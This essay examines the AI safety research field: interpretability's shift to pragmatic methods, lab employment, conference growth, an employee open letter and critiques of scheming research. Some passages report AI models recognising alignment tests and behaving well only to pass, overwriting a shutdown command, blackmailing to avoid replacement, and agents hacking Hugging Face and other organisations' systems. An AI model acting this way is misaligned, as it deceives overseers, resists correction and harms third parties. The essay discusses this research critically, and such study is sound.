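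They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Students wanted to work on it, effective altruist charities spent millions on grants, and many NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic. This gave the newcomers influence in universities, but it's weak evidence that academics respected them, since an academic who needs students and grants has reason to adopt a fashionable label regardless of what she thinks of the people who popularized it.

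The two groups have since become less separate. The newcomers publish at general machine learning conferences, though in 2024 they still rarely used the specialised NLP tracks. In 2025 a peer-reviewed journal published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues. Its authors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MATS, Harvard and MIT.

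### DeepMind changes direction

In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had been disappointed by progress towards that goal, both its own and other people's. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models that reason at length or act as agents, and new models were behaving in ways worth studying directly, such as noticing when someone was testing them.

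Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024. A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, *x*, which people can't read. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild it from a small number of recognisable features:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is the pattern of numbers that stands for one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. In a common version, researchers train the autoencoder to minimise

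loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first part measures how much the copy x̂ differs from the original, and the second penalizes using many features. A larger λ gives a simpler description but a less accurate copy. The team tried to improve this trade-off, but an autoencoder with a smaller error isn't necessarily more useful, and the researchers couldn't say how small the error had to be.

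Researchers learned more about sparse autoencoders by trying them on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few of the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Using the features to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody was looking for, and they helped researchers find a hidden goal in a model.

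The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey therefore looked for a pattern in its internal state that went with recognising a test. In its simplest form, the calculation is

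v = x(prompt that seems to be a test) − x(prompt that doesn't)

They then subtracted a multiple of *v* from the model's internal state as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best version of *v* came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. DeepMind's researchers warn that anyone who does this must check that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention.

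They concluded from this that interpretability researchers should choose a task that measures progress towards a safety goal, try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only if those fail. NLP researchers had learned a similar lesson about probes and baselines several years earlier. The team acknowledged the influence of both academics and the safety community. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, Nanda also argued for work that researchers can test on today's models.

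One long-standing sceptic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thought the outcome was foreseeable and blamed the community's "genius worship culture", naming Olah. Nanda's team was milder, calling full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and not asking others to stop. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes mechanistic methods as promising alongside others, but warns that they may capture only part of what a model computes.

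The change affects researchers whose reputations depend on fully explaining how models work more than it affects other interpretability researchers. Lindsey's team understood little of what was happening inside the model, but they could fix the broken test because they knew how to work with its internals. But a team that judges itself by tasks may start to pursue high scores for their own sake. In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving a metric. DeepMind's team recognised the danger and gave the example of a lie detector that gets an excellent score by catching only models that openly admit to lying, while missing real deception.

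### Theorists and independent researchers

Ngo also objected to DeepMind's plan, in a long comment on what he thinks his generation of safety researchers has lost. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. In his view, large parts of the field no longer try to solve misalignment, though he later said he meant other work more than Nanda's. He wrote that many of the older theorists had given up too, but "they at least know what they've given up on".

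One commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people don't think survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of AI, and so had helped cause the problem. Ngo answered that early AI researchers did want to understand thinking, but that the field put this off when deep learning gave it scores to improve. He admitted that this kind of explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

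Theory had also lost support inside the community before DeepMind's announcement. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024, nine thought the community relied too much on abstract arguments for AI risk, and four of them made the same complaint about its research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that past projects based only on theory "did not work that well" and expected the same of current ones. However, nobody then at MIRI took part, so the people being criticized had little chance to reply. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he has since quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

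Theorists lost influence partly because of the labs' money and models, and partly because their colleagues changed their minds. Some had stopped believing in the work, and others, like Hubinger, thought it had been reasonable once but that better options now existed. Ngo could still be right that the field gave up too early, since scientists can neglect a good question for years because another one is easier to make progress on.

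Access to models has become a mark of standing. David Krueger told Transformer that some researchers without access to the best models feel that their work matters less. The labs also attract researchers with higher pay. A typical doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Some questions require access to a lab's own models. Lindsey's team could not have corrected the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without changing the model's internal state. But researchers can now study similar behaviour, including recognising tests, by training freely available models to show it. Access is therefore a poor measure of a researcher's ability. A good experiment on an open model, which outsiders can repeat, may be worth more than a careless one on the newest system.

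Independent researchers also depend on who they know. Alex Altair, who recently chose people for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person". A stranger who lacks the vetting that comes with a job at a well-known lab may have only a few forum posts to show.

Some theorists have kept their influence. By late 2025 Paul Christiano headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. But he had also worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so his career doesn't show how a theorist without lab experience would have fared. Apart from headcounts, such as the eight people still working on agent foundations in 2025, the evidence about theorists' standing consists of personal accounts like these.

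### Should a safety researcher take a lab job?

Remmelt Ellen, an activist against AI development, thinks that safety researchers who work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic do more harm than good. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, from 2024, he argues that:

- other engineers make AI systems more complex faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them;
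- methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies build and sell more capable ones;
- managers can move staff to work they never agreed to do, and those who refuse may lose their jobs;
- a visible safety team helps a company attract idealistic engineers and reassure politicians and customers.

Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, for advertising jobs at the labs. Benjamin Hilton replied for the organisation that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. The organisation's article on working at such companies told people to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining one that might do great harm. Ellen doubted that many applicants read it, since they could click straight from the job board to the company's page. After he complained, 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged,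 which looked closer to capabilities work than it had at first.

A commenter made a better case for joining. If a safety researcher turns down a job, the lab will hire someone else, probably less skilled and less worried about the risks. The research that makes the company look good will go ahead, only slightly worse, and the company will lack an employee who might have persuaded colleagues to be careful. The commenter even thought people could do more good in capabilities jobs, because managers can easily dismiss a warning from someone whose whole job is safety.

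This argument is reasonable for one person's decision, but Ellen also asked what would happen if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs. The labs might then find it harder to claim that people who care about safety approve of them. Another reader similarly asked whether the recommendations improved the labs' public image.

The persuasion the commenter describes can also work in the other direction. A worried newcomer may influence colleagues, but a large group of well-paid colleagues may influence the newcomer more. Three of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the safety community was too close to the companies. They worried that lab employees' judgement might suffer, and noted that contracts can limit what people say about an employer even after they leave. Daniel Filan, another participant, compared the situation to three big oil companies all founded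 by people worried about climate change.

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other labs, as one would expect if safety-minded employees influence one another. But he has also met people there who believe the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. He draws on his own conversations, and nobody has measured how employees' views change after they join.

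In 2024 the same commenter said there were no whistleblowers because AI wasn't dangerous yet, and predicted that employees would quit once it was. Several have since left in protest. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) describes many responses from other researchers and from politicians in both parties. Four days after his posts, the heads of both companies publicly supported slower AI development.

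Mowshowitz calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point, but it's hard to separate its effect from that of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face in July. Others had given similar warnings for years and received less attention. Coxon was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had worked at both companies and said he had seen how fast their systems were improving. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, was hard to dismiss because, by Mowshowitz's account, he isn't especially worried about human extinction but still thought the company was careless about more ordinary risks.

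Their resignations are evidence that a lab job can give a researcher public authority. But an employee can resign in protest only once, and afterwards has no say in what the company does and no access to its unreleased models. Someone who takes a lab job mainly to be able to warn the public also has to decide when the danger is great enough to justify resigning. They may have to make that decision without seeing the most sensitive work and after years among colleagues who have decided to stay.

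## Did the lab teams make the field less insular?

Safety's share of the papers at the big machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and most of the recent papers have no detectable link to the safety community's organisations. The lab teams may have contributed to this growth, since they were doing experimental safety research years before most academics took an interest, but other things changed in the same years. The growth also doesn't show that the field became more open to criticism.

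### What brought the newcomers in?

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the lab teams made the field less insular. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave outsiders a list of tasks in 2016, and Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning philosophical worries about extinction into a technical research agenda. Yet safety made up only about 1% of conference papers in 2022. If well-defined problems and the example of two famous companies had been enough to attract academics, more would have come by then.

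Safety's share of accepted conference papers grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2022. The factor was 1.6 in 2023 and 2.7 in 2024, then about 1.5 and 1.4 in the next two years. At the early growth rate, the conferences would have accepted about 190 safety papers in 2024, but they accepted 370. The early rate is based on at most a few dozen papers a year and could easily be wrong, but even if the share had doubled in 2024, the conferences would have accepted only about 270.

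ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, which left researchers little time to respond before the deadlines for the 2023 conferences. The jump came in 2024, after they had had more time. Other signs of interest fit this explanation. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra told the publication that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

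However, the effect of ChatGPT's fame is hard to separate from the effect of academics gaining access to capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, academics had few capable, general-purpose systems in which to study misbehaviour. Chat models that anyone could download became common only in 2023, and a doctoral student could then test one for deception on a university's computers. This wider access would also have produced a jump in 2024.

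Some academics hardly had to change subject to work on AI safety. Researchers in natural language processing were already interpreting language models in 2018, and as the models became more important, more of this work began to look like safety research. Critics may also have helped broaden the field. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) say that AI safety expanded to include subjects such as technical governance and system safety in response to complaints about its homogeneity. But the system safety work they cite dates from 2022 and 2023, and the complaints date from 2023 to 2025, so some of the broadening probably predates the complaints.

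The lab teams also contributed to ChatGPT, because their researchers had developed RLHF. If Demis Hassabis is right that nobody could have built a real chatbot without RLHF, the teams did help make the field less insular, though mostly by making a popular product possible. People who credit the teams with this usually mean that they set an example of good research.

The clearest sign that newcomers followed the labs' example is their choice of topics. The labs published most on human feedback, interpretability and robustness, and the three largest safety topics at the conferences are interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness. The labs probably influenced this choice, although language models make these subjects easy for anyone to study.

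### How to tell the causes apart

Researchers could learn more by counting preprints by month, since yearly conference counts are too coarse. If the growth began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, publicity is the more likely cause. If it began when good models became free to download, the models themselves probably mattered more. The labs would deserve more credit if work on each topic grew soon after they published a new method for it.

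Publicity and better models should have increased the number of papers on fairness and truthfulness in language models as well as on safety. If only safety papers jumped in 2024, the explanation must be something specific to safety, such as the lab teams or the field's funders. The count of conference papers already uses these categories, so checking this would require no new data.

Somebody could also survey people who published their first safety paper in 2024, asking what they had worked on before, which papers had interested them in the subject and who had paid for the work. Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that language models and ChatGPT brought in most of the newcomers, and the lab teams influenced what they did when they arrived.

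### The employees' letter

A field becomes more open when outsiders can join it and when they can change what its members believe. The labs have helped outsiders join by recruiting academics and their own engineers for safety work. Worries about AI have also spread to many lab employees who don't work on safety.

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), from employees of nearly a dozen firms (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on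 US govt*). The signatories included safety researchers such as Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Anca Dragan, but also the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whose main job is to make models more capable.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

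| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic a few months earlier. Even if that number had doubled by July and all of them had signed, more than 300 of Anthropic's signatures would have come from other employees. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September attracted much attention, didn't work on safety either. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining research, which makes models more capable (Newton, *The AI safety vibe shift*, 2026).

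The letter is weaker evidence that the signatories share the safety community's views. Mowshowitz, who supports it, points out that it doesn't spell out the full danger or call for a slowdown now, which let people with milder views sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one signatory at Google, Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. Signing also carried little risk at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed too. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing AI.

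Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign the letter as Google's. Anthropic has the closest ties to the safety community, so the community's ideas may have spread among coworkers there. That would fit the influence Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe, in which the community changes the industry but learns little from it. But some signatories gave their own reasons. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her. Gold adds that the letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers can become worried by such an incident without having read the safety community's writing, such as *Superintelligence*.

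### "Scheming" and the apes

If outsiders can change the field's beliefs, it should show in how researchers respond to criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025) compared research on scheming to the attempts to teach apes language. The paper came from inside AI safety, at the UK's AI Security Institute, but took its example from another science.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar successes, but nobody worked out how often an ape would produce an impressive combination by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to talk to his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without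 realising it. After he published this, funding for the research collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar faults. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms. In one experiment, for example, researchers gave a model maths problems and told it partway through to shut itself down. The model sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, perhaps because its instructions conflicted rather than because it was trying to survive. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver in much the same way. Researchers could run the dessert version as a control to find out how much of the behaviour comes from conflicting instructions.

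Summerfield and colleagues have weaker evidence of groupthink. They point mainly to the small, overlapping group of people who wrote most of the papers and belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They also found no sign that any of the primary studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been peer reviewed. But they didn't measure the overlap in authorship or compare it with that in another new field, where a few people may also write most of the papers, so their evidence supports a warning about groupthink more than a finding of it. They also praise the field's high standards for releasing data and code, which allow sceptics to repeat the experiments.

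Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collects replies from the researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies, since Summerfield and colleagues had themselves credited one of his papers with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, an author of Anthropic's blackmail study, thought the criticisms applied less broadly than a quick reading suggested. Aengus Lynch, who led that study, defended making the demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to teach people about the risks. His team had deliberately removed the model's harmless ways of avoiding replacement, but he pointed out that it could still have accepted being replaced.

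Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the blackmail study, was glad that someone had written the critique and accepted much of it. He agreed that researchers need good controls to estimate how often a model will misbehave, but thought controls mattered less when the aim was to find one counterexample to the claim that a model always behaves well. He rejected the objection to describing models as having beliefs and intentions. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose villainous roles reveal little about the person playing them. Hubinger answered that users mostly deal with one role, the assistant, so that character's intentions are what matter for safety.

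In these replies, the researchers conceded some points and gave reasons for disputing others, which doesn't look like the behavior of a closed group. Harry Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, thought the recommendations were hard to argue with and that people mainly disagreed about how far existing studies fell short.

Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, also helped review 445 tests of AI systems across many subjects. Transformer reports that his team found vague concepts, weak scoring and exaggerated claims in many of the papers describing the tests. So these faults are common across machine learning, and safety researchers won't get rid of them just by working more like other machine learning researchers. Mindermann wished that people in machine learning had more training in experimental design, and he and others thought behavioural and cognitive scientists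 could teach it. For this problem, hiring psychologists would help the labs more than hiring machine learning researchers does.

### Who publishes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to look for the field's boundaries. They started with 102,329 conference papers and used keyword lists and a language model to select the 6,442 on safety or ethics, which had 20,690 authors. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed, then mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

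In a co-authorship map, your co-authors are one step away from you and their other co-authors are two steps away. Five or fewer steps separated 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. If the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random on the same map, the figure would be 21.5%. The two groups are therefore further apart than they would be by chance, but the difference is fairly small.

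The more striking figure, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group, needs some care. At first it looks odd, because it is higher than the figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) alone. Suppose there are 100 collaborations between two safety researchers. For these to be 73.5% of all the collaborations involving safety researchers, there must be 36 across the divide. For those 36 to be the remaining 31.8% of ethics researchers' collaborations, there must be 77 between two ethics researchers. The share that stays within a group is then

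(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

The figures are consistent if everyone belongs to one of two groups, but Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, as mixed. The calculation seems either to omit these people, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, or to assign them to one side. Even with two groups of about these sizes, about half of all partnerships would fall within a group if people collaborated at random. The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure probably overstates it.

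The best-connected 1% of authors also lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. If the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, they would still lie on 52.9%, so the share is high mostly because a few authors collaborate with a great many people, whatever their subject.

None of this shows whether the labs made the field less insular. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, not by where the researchers worked, and they left out preprints and company reports, where the lab teams publish much of their work. Their data begin in 2020, after the first lab teams had formed, so they can't compare the field before and after. They also took some of their safety keywords from surveys organised around the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Someone could add each author's employer to the data and test whether lab researchers connect the two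 fields more often than other safety researchers do.

Bo and colleagues found a similar divide when they surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and were more likely to undervalue studies of human subjects. About 71% of respondents worked in academia, so these habits aren't limited to the labs or LessWrong. A safety team that recruits from mainstream machine learning may bring them in.

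### The labs' influence on the field

Shared funders and workplaces still connect much of the field, including people who are supposed to check the labs. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It also reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that METR has hired from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that Anthropic hired METR to investigate how its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

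Few people outside these circles know enough to do such an investigation, and Transformer's sources said people generally handle the conflicts of interest in good faith. But METR's staff have friends and former colleagues at the companies they examine, and a reader who doesn't know the staff has little way to judge whether this affects their conclusions.

Oliver Habryka objects more broadly. He estimates that labs employ more than half of the field's talent, and he thinks their incentives therefore now strongly influence how hard people throughout AI safety believe alignment is and how confident they are that companies can build superintelligence safely. Members of the early community depended too much on one another's opinions. If Habryka is right, the field has replaced that problem with a different one, because many of its members now depend on companies that need alignment to be solvable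 soon.

Habryka suggests that the world might be better off without a single field of AI safety. Researchers in existing disciplines could study the problem on their own terms. He expects that they would often reason worse and have less suitable tools, but no one industry could so easily sway them all. Alternatively, he would like the field to have stronger institutions, such as journals or formal membership, so that its members could decide more deliberately how their views should change. A reader complained that his argument was too vague to act on, and Habryka gave no evidence that a lab job had changed anyone's opinion.

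Hubinger is a counterexample, since his job at a lab evidently hasn't made him an optimist or kept him from voicing his pessimism in public. In a 2022 talk he predicted that an advanced AI system would kill people if it thought it could. He now leads alignment science at Anthropic, and in September 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

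A survey could settle the matter by asking safety researchers how hard they think alignment is before they apply to a lab, and again a few years later. It would have to include people who were rejected or never applied, because labs could shift the field's opinion without changing anyone's mind. If labs mostly hire people who already think alignment is manageable, and give them the best models and the highest salaries, those people will have more influence than equally able researchers who disagree.
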